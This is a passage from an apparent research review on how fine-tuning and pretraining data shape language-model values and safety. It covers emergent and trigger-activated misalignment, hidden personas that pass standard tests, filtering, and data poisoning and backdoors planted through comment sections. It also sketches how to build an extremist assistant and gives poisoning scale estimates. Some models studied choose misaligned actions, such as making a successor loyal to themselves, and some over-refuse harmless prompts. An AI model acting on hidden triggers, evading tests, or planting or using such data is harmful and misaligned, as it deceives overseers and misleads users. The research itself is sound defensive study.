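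To test how much of the change needs training, the researchers put five of the training examples into the original GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to keep the same values on every topic. On new economics questions, right-leaning examples moved the average by 0.21, nearly as much as the 0.26 from fine-tuning. On unrelated subjects they barely moved it, while fine-tuning moved it by 0.19. Left-leaning examples did better, producing most of the shift that fine-tuning did. This suggests that training can add something that a short prompt does not, particularly when it goes against a model's existing lean. The comparison is not quite fair, because the prompt contained five examples and the training set contained 200.

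An even smaller set can give a model an extremist identity. Dubiński and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used 90 harmless personal answers matching Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. A filter would not flag any single answer as extremist. The questions all asked for the answer in a distinctive format, and the training data also included about 3,000 ordinary examples. The trained model behaved normally until a user asked for that format. In a repeat of the test, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked for the format.

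### Human-written and synthetic text

Language models wrote nearly all the training text in these experiments, and human-written text such as forum posts may not have the same effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first found persona features in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Strengthening one of these features made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned. That feature normally activates when someone tries to put a chatbot into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode.

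Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from Dolma 3 for those that activated such features most. These included descriptions of fictional villains, first-person accounts of abuse and domination, and mocking blog posts about politics. They turned the documents into training examples in two ways. In the first, a language model wrote a matching user request and removed web clutter, but kept the content, tone and meaning of the human text. In the second, it used the document only as a starting point for a new request and answer. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B at the same learning rate, with bad medical advice for comparison.

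| Training examples | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human-written documents with matching requests | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| 1,000 synthetic pairs based on the same material | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| 5,400 synthetic pairs of bad medical advice | 35.00% | 5.42% |

Training on the human-written documents mostly made the model incoherent and did not reliably cause emergent misalignment in any of the three models tested. Synthetic pairs did cause it, even when the documents came from a search based on a different model's features. Content still mattered, because synthetic pairs based on random web documents produced a misalignment rate of only 3.96% in Gemma 3.

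Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the request-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing made the difference. A third possibility is that the model, when asked to write a short new example from a long blog post about a villain, kept mainly the villainy and left out most of the post's plentiful harmless material.

Vetter and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on human-written data. But two months earlier, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues had reported producing it with chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but both caused some, so poor advice cannot be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning may also have weakened some of the models' safety training. Wang and colleagues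 had earlier found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the model became slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned before fine-tuning.

Graham and colleagues provide the closest test of ideology using human-written data. They trained GPT-4.1 on 147 questions and answers from the websites of right-leaning American think tanks and, separately, on 92 from left-leaning ones. No language model wrote or paraphrased any of the text. The right-leaning set moved the model's average by 0.07 and the left-leaning set by 0.11, each in the expected direction. These shifts are modest, but a model's worst answers can change much more than its average. Highly extreme answers to the provocative prompts rose from 0.4% to 24.7% after training on the right-leaning set and to 5.1% after the left-leaning one.

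Graham and colleagues consider this a weaker test than their main experiments. The two data sets differ in size and subject, the material is openly political, and they trained only one model on each set. Even so, the test shows that human-written text can change a model's views well beyond the subject of the text.

The chemistry answers and most of the think-tank material were written to answer a question, while Vetter's documents had requests attached afterwards. This suggests that the format matters more than whether a machine wrote the words, but only tentatively, because the studies used different models and measured different things. A direct test would have people write answers with the same content as Vetter's synthetic ones.

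### What this means for forum posts

Raw forum posts are more like Vetter's web documents than like think-tank explainers. Fine-tuning a model on a modest number of them would probably make it write like the forum, with many incoherent answers, before it became a capable assistant with extremist opinions on everything. GPT-4chan is consistent with this, since it imitated posters very well. But forum threads do contain replies, and GPT-4chan's training set had over 100 million posts, while Vetter's had 1,000 documents. Results from small sets may not hold at that scale.

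Anyone who wants a more persuasive extremist assistant could have an open-weight model rewrite the posts as questions and answers. The evidence suggests that this would work better than raw posts, and that a thousand examples might be enough to see an effect. If the training answers stated an ideology openly, the model would learn it directly rather than from indirect clues, and only its spread to other subjects would depend on generalisation. A filter that looks for extremist text may do little to prevent this, given the effect of harmless-looking answers about music.

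The results are weaker evidence about the effect of extremist posts that a crawler collects by accident. Those posts enter pretraining as raw text, mixed with billions of other documents, whereas these experiments concentrated their material in a short final stage. Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to test the effect of adding or removing documents in pretraining.

### Defences during fine-tuning

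The simplest defence is to mix harmful or slanted examples with ordinary ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations in various proportions, then asked them the usual test questions. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer like code.

| Model | Usual questions, up to 90% insecure code | Code format, 20% insecure code | Code format, 90% insecure code |
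|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Much of the misalignment remained after mixing, although the usual test detected almost none of it. In the second test, a cue from the training data could bring it out, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. This resembles the earlier example of a model that answers neutral prompts normally but switches to a forum's voice when a prompt contains the forum's slang. A model trained on a mixture of extremist posts and ordinary conversation might pass a standard safety test and still respond to the movement's supporters in their own terms.

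Mixing also gave uneven results with political material. When Graham and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary examples, the left-leaning economics model kept about half its shift and still leaned left in all ten areas, while the right-leaning model kept a clear shift in only two. Spreading a fixed amount of harmful data over more subjects does not seem to help either. In Nadaf's test, training on four subjects together raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than merging the changes from four models trained on one subject each. But aligned answers also became more likely, and a measure comparing the two probabilities gave the opposite result. Graded answers were not reliably more misaligned with four subjects than with one.

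Training a model on harmless data afterwards can reduce the damage, though not always completely. Wang and colleagues removed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with about 200 ordinary examples. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, after which GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time to the usual questions and 0.41% in the code format. In *An Emergent Mirage*, models also seemed to recover after a few good examples and then resist further harm, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models became vulnerable again.

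Stopping training early may help too. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, misalignment appeared only after the model had nearly finished learning its task. In their medical experiments, early stopping avoided the broader damage in 67% of cases. Betley and colleagues doubt that this is reliable, because in their runs the model was still improving at the task when misalignment began. Also, someone who wants a harmful model has no reason to stop early.

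A company that offers fine-tuning can screen customers' data before training, but *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ordinary content filters miss. Two filters flagged 76% to 99% of sets containing openly dangerous medical and financial advice. But wrong answers to maths problems can also misalign a model. The misalignment rate in Qwen3.6-27B rose from 4% with slight errors to more than 60% with glaring ones. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained models on false versions of 12 news facts, and the filters flagged at most 2.2% of this material.

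Developers can also screen texts using persona directions. They run each text through the model and measure how far the model's internal activity points along a direction such as dishonesty. In the study by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, this method picked out the false facts but could not predict how much misalignment they would cause. The researchers had two sets of answers for each false fact, one from a model told to assert it and the other from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, yet both sets scored about the same on every persona direction.

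A screen might also miss material unlike the data used to build it, as the mismatch between advice and code suggests. Graham and colleagues did not test whether persona directions would flag their music answers. Checking the model during training may be more useful than checking the data. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes rose before misaligned answers appeared in their tests.

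Inoculation prompting is meant to change what the model learns from bad examples. During training, the developer adds an instruction that explains the behaviour, such as a system prompt telling the model to be malicious, and leaves it out when people use the model. As in the educational comparison, the reasoning is that if the instruction accounts for the bad answer, training should change the model's default character less.

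Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the 90 answers about Hitler, with the training instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction kept the persona from appearing in nine of ten models when there was no system prompt. When the researchers restored the instruction, those nine models gave their name as Hitler almost every time. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger the persona, and so could a request to be funny when roleplaying. A different training instruction worked much better, and only wording very similar to it brought the persona back.

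The same thing happened with insecure code. For the version of GPT-4.1 trained on it, one of the most effective triggers was an instruction to tell it like it is, not to fear offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone of the post. This closely resembles the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts about Hitler. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code became misaligned when given the same instruction. This shows that a model's training can determine whether such an instruction is dangerous, though it does not show that Grok had harmful training.

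A developer who knows the training data can test for hidden misalignment with prompts that resemble it. People who download a fine-tuned model usually don't know what it was trained on, so they would have to guess which phrase or format might trigger the misalignment.

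## Whether removing text, adding text or later training does most for safety

Researchers study how a training corpus affects a model's behaviour by training several models on corpora that differ in one respect and giving them all the same tests. Results so far suggest that removing text works well for limiting dangerous knowledge but poorly for preventing bad conduct. Adding good examples and explanations does more to improve conduct, although later training can undo much of the gain.

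Because these experiments are expensive, researchers use small models and often train each version only once. Each main model in the study by Tice and colleagues, for example, took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end AI chip. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early set of experiments in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the largest models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained existing base models on additional text instead of starting from scratch.

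| Study | Parameters | What differed between the models | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Strictness of the toxicity filter | Writing and recognising toxic text, answering questions |
| Li and colleagues | About 1 billion | Share of 4chan posts | Toxic output before and after attempts to suppress it |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Text about how AI systems behave | Choices in dilemmas about AI |
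| Maini and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Harmful text kept, removed, rewritten or tagged | Compliance with harmful requests |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | 1.7 and 3 billion | Harmful text kept, removed or given a comment | Values, and resistance to jailbreaks |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology text related to weapons | Knowledge, before and after attacks |
| Baines and colleagues | 12 to 110 billion | Documents describing a motive | Whether the model acted on the motive |

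None of these studies tested whether a model would adopt a movement's ideology. The 4chan posts were the closest thing to extremist text that any of them used.

### Filtering toxic text

Longpre and colleagues scored every document in C4 with Perspective API, from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and removed those above a chosen threshold. Models trained with stricter filters wrote less toxic text, but were worse at answering questions on unrelated subjects and at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning on examples of what to look for.

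| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

The last row is for a model trained after an inverse filter had removed the least toxic documents. This model was the best at recognising toxicity on every test set.

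Some of the decline in question answering may come from having less text to learn from, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter removed 8% of the corpus and the answers improved. Another reason may be that toxic text is often well written. The books in the Pile, another public corpus, were unusually profane and also scored highly for quality. Leaving them out reduced toxic output by about 6% and the ability to recognise toxicity by about 1%.

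The study has two weaknesses. It used Perspective API both to select documents for removal and to score the models' output, so neither the filter nor the test would catch any kind of abuse that Perspective API misses. The models also had no post-training as assistants, so the study doesn't show whether post-training could suppress toxic output while keeping the ability to recognise it, which a developer today needs to know.

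### Adding 4chan posts

Li and colleagues tested their theory that training on more toxic text makes a model's internal direction for toxicity more separate from those for other concepts. They kept the amount of text from C4 constant, added 4chan posts to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus, and trained two models on each mixture.

The researchers began with a toy model that had to store 12 kinds of sequence in 4 dimensions. When one kind was rare, the direction representing it overlapped heavily with the others, but the overlap fell as they added examples of it. They then tested the full-sized models with probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether the text it is processing is toxic. On average, probes were only about one percentage point more accurate on the model with 25% 4chan data than on the clean model. The gain was larger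 among the most accurate probes, which matter most because steering acts only on the 30 parts of the model where probes work best.

The table below compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column gives the average of −log p on ordinary web text, so a higher number means the model predicts ordinary language less well. Each cell gives the clean model's result first.

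| Method of suppression | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Average −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4, 49.5 | 31.2, 46.1 | 2.60, 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1, 29.1 | 31.0, 24.8 | 2.62, 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3, 16.3 | 24.8, 20.1 | 2.63, 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3, 8.2 | 20.4, 14.3 | 2.72, 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8, 2.6 | 13.3, 7.1 | 2.88, 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3, 37.6 | 28.0, 25.8 | 2.68, 2.71 |
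| Training on preferred answers | 38.9, 27.5 | 29.7, 13.0 | 2.71, 2.73 |

The model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without intervention, but less toxic after every attempt to suppress toxicity. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but stayed below the clean model's level.

Comparing the steering rows at the same setting exaggerates the benefit, because that setting damages the 4chan model's general language more. It is fairer to compare settings that do similar damage, such as medium steering of the clean model (2.72) and weak steering of the 4chan model (2.65). At those settings, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (16.3 against 28.3), but the two are almost equal on RealToxicityPrompts (20.1 and 20.4).

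The last row, on direct preference optimisation, is better evidence. This common form of post-training shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the preferred one. The 4chan model was much less toxic afterwards on both sets of prompts, with almost no extra loss of language quality. The benefit therefore doesn't depend entirely on steering, though the 4chan data added very little to ordinary fine-tuning on good answers.

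The evidence on jailbreaks is thin. Li and colleagues attacked the models with 200 prompts that software had optimised to get harmful answers. Without steering, about four-fifths of the prompts succeeded against each model. With strong steering, 46% succeeded against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

Ten percent is also about 200 times the estimated share of extremist and hateful documents in Dolma. The experiment didn't test any share between 0% and 5%, so its results don't show whether developers should remove the small amount of such text in an ordinary crawl.

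### Good and bad examples of AI behaviour

Tice and colleagues compared removing bad examples with adding good ones. They trained four models on about 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). The first was trained on ordinary web data. For the second, they used a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents, and replaced it by repeating other text. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

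In the test, each model chose between two actions as an AI assistant. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers drew 2,671 questions from articles about AI safety and, for each one, generated thousands of documents about similar situations. They drew another 1,503 from textbooks and generated no documents for those, to check whether the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

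| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. Filtering helped less, and a model trained with both did about as well as one trained with good examples alone. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers tailored the good examples to the kinds of situation in the test, while the filter was a crude list of terms. The test also only required choosing the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

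All four models then went through the same post-training. With a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model with bad examples did better than the unfiltered one but worse than the one with good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, the same idea as in the 4chan study. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the finished model stayed more misaligned. Developers who keep harmful text for its educational value would therefore do better to use it early in pretraining.

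Good examples also worked when added late in training. A model trained on them only in a short final stage, about 1% of its training, did two percentage points worse than one trained on them throughout. Developers can therefore try the method fairly cheaply on an existing base model. However, the method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points, and it did not protect models from emergent misalignment after harmful fine-tuning.

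These results come from text about AI, not extremist speech. A story about a treacherous AI describes the character an assistant has to play, whereas a racist forum post describes a human speaker, and a model may not treat it as information about how an assistant behaves. So the fall from 45% to 31% doesn't show how much a developer would gain by filtering out extremist text. The closest equivalent for extremism would be adding accounts of an assistant that answers a recruiter's arguments well, which none of these studies tried.

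### Rewriting harmful text or adding comments

Maini and colleagues compared several alternatives to deleting harmful text. They gave all their models the same safety training, after which nearly all harmful requests failed. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tried the harmful requests again. Even harmless fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, so the second test shows how much safety remains when the effects of safety training fade.

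| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags added | About 8% |

The rewritten documents are like the conversation about lynching described earlier. The refusals are dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. The moral lessons are articles that a language model wrote from such dialogues. The warning tags, the special markers described earlier, worked much better when used in pretraining than when used only in fine-tuning, which left a success rate of about 30%.

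Training on only the safest documents made the model slightly less safe than training on all of them. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That agrees with the findings on toxicity, but a gap of five percentage points between two small models is weak evidence by itself. The table also can't show how well refusals or moral lessons would work alone, because each later row includes everything in the row before.

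Some of the improvement may come from a general reluctance to answer. Maini and colleagues found no such problem when they tested 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that the released model refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, about twice the rate of the paper's own models of the same size. With the paper's post-training, the same base model refused 17.3%, but more attacks succeeded. A model as cautious as the released one might refuse a historian's questions about fascism as well as a recruiter's.

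In their own experiments, the researchers kept harmful documents and added comments to them. A classifier flagged documents making up 5.5% of the training text as harmful. A language model read part of each one and wrote a first-person reflection on it, guided by written principles. It did the same for an equal amount of harmless text, so that reflections would not appear only beside harmful material. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and lengthened the corpus by only 0.55%.

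At 3 billion parameters, the models with comments resisted jailbreaks better than both the unfiltered model and one trained without the harmful documents. Models that had seen comments throughout pretraining also followed the principles best. They outperformed the unfiltered model by 18 percentage points on dilemmas about AI that the principles did not cover. With 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the training text, that advantage was only about 2 points, so small experiments may understate the benefit of this kind of curation.

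Adding comments only at the end of pretraining made the model resist jailbreaks well but did not improve its choices in the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues got more encouraging results from late additions, but their good examples dealt with situations much like those in their test. Late additions may teach a model particular behaviour without changing how it weighs values in general.

One of the smaller experiments let the model read the harmful documents but trained it to predict only the comments on them. Most of the improvement in following the principles disappeared. Comments seem to work best when the model learns the harmful text and the response to it together. The experiment used a single small model, but it is the most direct evidence here for keeping harmful text in context.

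### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better on scientific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list the key terms in 24,453 papers on biology with possible military uses. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining corpus. A milder version sent such documents to a classifier during the final stage of pretraining and kept those it labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

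People and models can often guess the answers to multiple-choice tests. On the standard test of this knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their knowledge of other subjects did not suffer.

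The filtered models also resisted the researchers' attempts to restore the knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned the models on the papers for 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by the best post-training methods. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, but it had no such effect on the filtered models. The protection is still modest in absolute terms, since the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two chips.

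Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies. When the researchers put a relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data to make the real facts harder to learn. This did not help and often raised the models' scores.

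Casper and colleagues find the same pattern in a wider review. Filters that cover a whole field of science or engineering seem to give lasting protection, while filters for toxicity, for willingness to comply with harmful requests or for very narrow scientific topics do not. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The reason is hard to know because developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how.

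### Why knowledge and attitudes may differ

This pattern fits O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis that filtering data can keep a model from learning precise knowledge but not general attitudes. A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be.

Switching a model between characters it already knows should take far less data than teaching it a new subject, although real training is more complicated than the calculations below. In the earlier calculation, ten independent examples were enough to give a model even odds of playing a malicious character. That is about 10 bits of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds, and almost any hateful text could supply it. Suppose instead that a model lacks 1,000 unrelated facts, and four answers to each seem equally likely. Learning one fact does not help with the next, so the fine-tuner has to supply 2 bits for each, or 2,000 bits in total.

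A laboratory procedure is also easier to filter out than hostility, because it may appear in a few hundred papers that share technical vocabulary. Hostility appears in novels, court reports, history books and family arguments. A model can learn what a hateful speaker sounds like from any of these, but removing them all would leave a poor corpus.

A filter can remove a movement's slang and in-jokes because they are so specific, but moderators need models that understand them. A model trained without a movement's code words would probably be worse at spotting its posts, going by the results of Longpre and colleagues.

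### How well the gains survive later training

Baines and colleagues ran the main test of added text on larger models. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-allocation charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example decisions in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. In the final test, the charter favored a crew that was not the cheapest.

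The largest model, with 110 billion parameters, usually followed the motive described in its training documents. It chose the charter's crew 90% of the time after training on documents about the charter, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on documents about profit. The researchers then replaced 164 of the example decisions (2%) with ones that favoured the other motive. Charter-following fell to 13% and profit-seeking to 46%. The conflicting examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens, compared with 190 million in the documents.

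The reasoning is the same as for insecure code that the user had asked for. If a decision fits both motives, it isn't evidence for either, so thousands of such examples don't change the model's starting assumption. But a decision that a charter-follower would almost never make is strong evidence against that motive, and a few of them can outweigh a large amount of pretraining text. Text added in pretraining may matter mainly for questions that later training leaves open.

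This would also explain the different result of Tice and colleagues, in which the effect of good examples survived post-training. Their post-training data dealt mostly with users' harmful requests and included little about AI systems seeking power, so little in it would have weakened that effect. Companies' own results are mixed too. Baines and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which the effects of added text tended to disappear when models learned to reason, and work at Anthropic in which they could persist through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results).

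Added text was also a weak way to teach rules that later training did not cover. In another experiment, the example decisions covered only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on documents about the charter raised the 110-billion-parameter model's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone apply them. A developer who wants a model to reject a movement's arguments should therefore include worked examples as well as statements of principle.

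After training on the conflicting examples, the charter model made different decisions but still described the charter accurately and said it preferred following rules to making profit. A developer could easily miss this damage, because asking a model about its values is a poor check on whether later training has altered its behaviour. The dispatcher's world is artificial, and the researchers ran most versions only once, but the effect appeared at every model size in their main comparison.

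Harmless later training can also weaken safety. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, models that had complied with about 2% of plainly harmful requests complied with 20% to 60% after fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples. Comments in pretraining gave no clear protection against this, although the models that had seen them from the start still did better on values than the others. When the researchers mixed 3,000 of the original safety examples into the fine-tuning data, the rate stayed at about 2% for every model. This helps a company that wants to adapt a model safely, but someone who wants an extremist chatbot would leave those examples out.

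Checking later training data one example at a time may not be enough either. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models can become misaligned after fine-tuning on answers that were appropriate in their original context. A reply that suits one situation may be discriminatory or unsafe in another, so a filter that examines only the reply would miss the problem. Developers need to test the finished model as well as the data.

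### Which combination works best

The clearest comparison for behaviour comes from the dilemmas that Tice and colleagues gave their models. Filtering reduced the rate of misaligned choices by 14 percentage points, post-training with a suitable system prompt reduced the unfiltered model's rate by 11, and adding good examples reduced it by 36. Post-training might have done better with examples aimed at the same problems, and it did very well in the study by Maini and colleagues until further fine-tuning eroded its effect. For a company that runs its own model and controls all later training, good post-training may provide most of the safety benefit. Pretraining matters more for an open-weight model, which other people will fine-tune.

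The results favour filtering out only attack instructions and other technical material that is dangerous because it is specific. Developers would keep most other harmful text but rewrite it or add comments to it, as early in pretraining as they can. They would also add examples of an assistant handling such material well, which can come late. Post-training should then reinforce the same behaviour, since even a few contradictory examples can reverse it, and each later round of fine-tuning should include some of the original safety examples.

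Nobody has tested this whole combination on one model, and applying it to extremism means extrapolating from work on toxicity, biology and stories about AI. These experiments give little support for deliberately adding extremist posts. The benefit of 4chan data appeared in models of about 1 billion parameters, trained on far larger shares of it than ordinary corpora contain, and the test measured rudeness and abuse more than ideology. The experiments also don't support removing every extremist document however much effort it takes. A developer who has to choose would probably gain more from writing a million good responses to extremist claims than from searching for the last few thousand documents that make them.

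## Text planted by outsiders to change what models learn

Outsiders write most of the text in a training corpus, however carefully the developer curates it. A small, organised group can make the corpus unrepresentative by publishing far more than its share in places where crawlers collect text, such as its own websites or the comments under other people's articles. Crawlers copy pages without checking how many people are behind them, so one office with translation software can look like hundreds of news outlets. This is called data poisoning if the aim is to change what models learn. It succeeds only if the planted text gets past the developer's filters and affects the finished model.

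### How few documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a model depends on the number of planted documents, not their percentage of the corpus. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on pretraining data that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents.

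The planted documents were meant to teach the models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The models would write gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

It is less surprising that a fixed number of planted documents can be enough, even as the corpus grows, when nobody else uses the trigger phrase. Suppose a corpus has 1 million documents about immigration and an attacker adds 250 more that contain the trigger. Those 250 are 0.025% of the documents on immigration but 100% of the documents containing the trigger. If the rest of the corpus grows twentyfold, their share of the immigration documents falls to about 0.001%, but they are still the only ones containing the trigger.

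Writing gibberish on cue is one simple habit, far narrower than an ideology, which would have to show in answers to everyday questions. On those questions, planted text competes with many genuine documents.

Souly and colleagues also taught models to switch from English to German after a trigger. In fine-tuning, they taught models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests could help someone extract extremist text, but outsiders have less access to fine-tuning data than to the public web. More pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the study did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training.

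### The route through comment sections

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how planted text could reach a corpus through public comment sections. They considered an attacker who posts automated comments on other people's websites but has no access to the developer's systems. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that a planted comment ends up in the finished corpus:

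P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment captured) × P(page passes filters)

Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step. The researchers estimated the first from 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl archive. To estimate the others, they replaced real comments with planted ones in saved copies of pages, then ran the copies through the tools used to make Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites. The table applies their results to 100,000 pages.

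| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes checks for English | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The overall chance is therefore about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But that comparison counts whole pages, and the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words.

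The filters did little to single out planted text. Of the captured pages, 5.5% of those with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of those with their original comments. The filters assess each page as a whole, so the quality of an article can help a false claim in the comments below it pass. However, repeatedly revising the comments to suit the filters did not significantly improve their chances of passing.

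At these rates, an attacker who wanted 250 planted pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,000 would have comment sections. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate treats every comment section as open, but in a separate count only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. Moderators and spam protection would also stop some comments. The number would be lower for a multilingual corpus, because its developer would keep many of the pages that the English checks removed.

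Advertisements turned out not to work as a way for attackers to plant text. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

### From gibberish to opinions

The 250-page target comes from the gibberish experiments, so it doesn't show how many comments would change the opinions in a model's output. Graf and colleagues tested this separately by planting comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the results for their largest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters.

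| Planted share of training text | Favours promoted company after pretraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Planted comments clearly changed the base models, but ordinary post-training removed most of the effect. At the highest share of planted comments, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest kept about 14%. Comments without question-and-answer labels are harder to filter out, but they had no lasting effect on the largest model.

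Even the smallest share, 0.001%, would take roughly 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each, because the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens and 0.001% of that is 520,000. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 250,000 comments to get that many into a corpus. The 250 gibberish documents contained a similar amount of text, about 420,000 tokens, because each was much longer than a comment.

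The results suggest that the amount of planted text may matter more than its share for opinions too, at least in base models. A 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% planted text and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% each trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 planted tokens. The first model's preference between two car makers shifted by 9.5 percentage points and the second's by 11.1, although the second had trained on about 11 times as much other text. But such a preference is much simpler than an ideology, and few genuine documents compare the two car makers directly.

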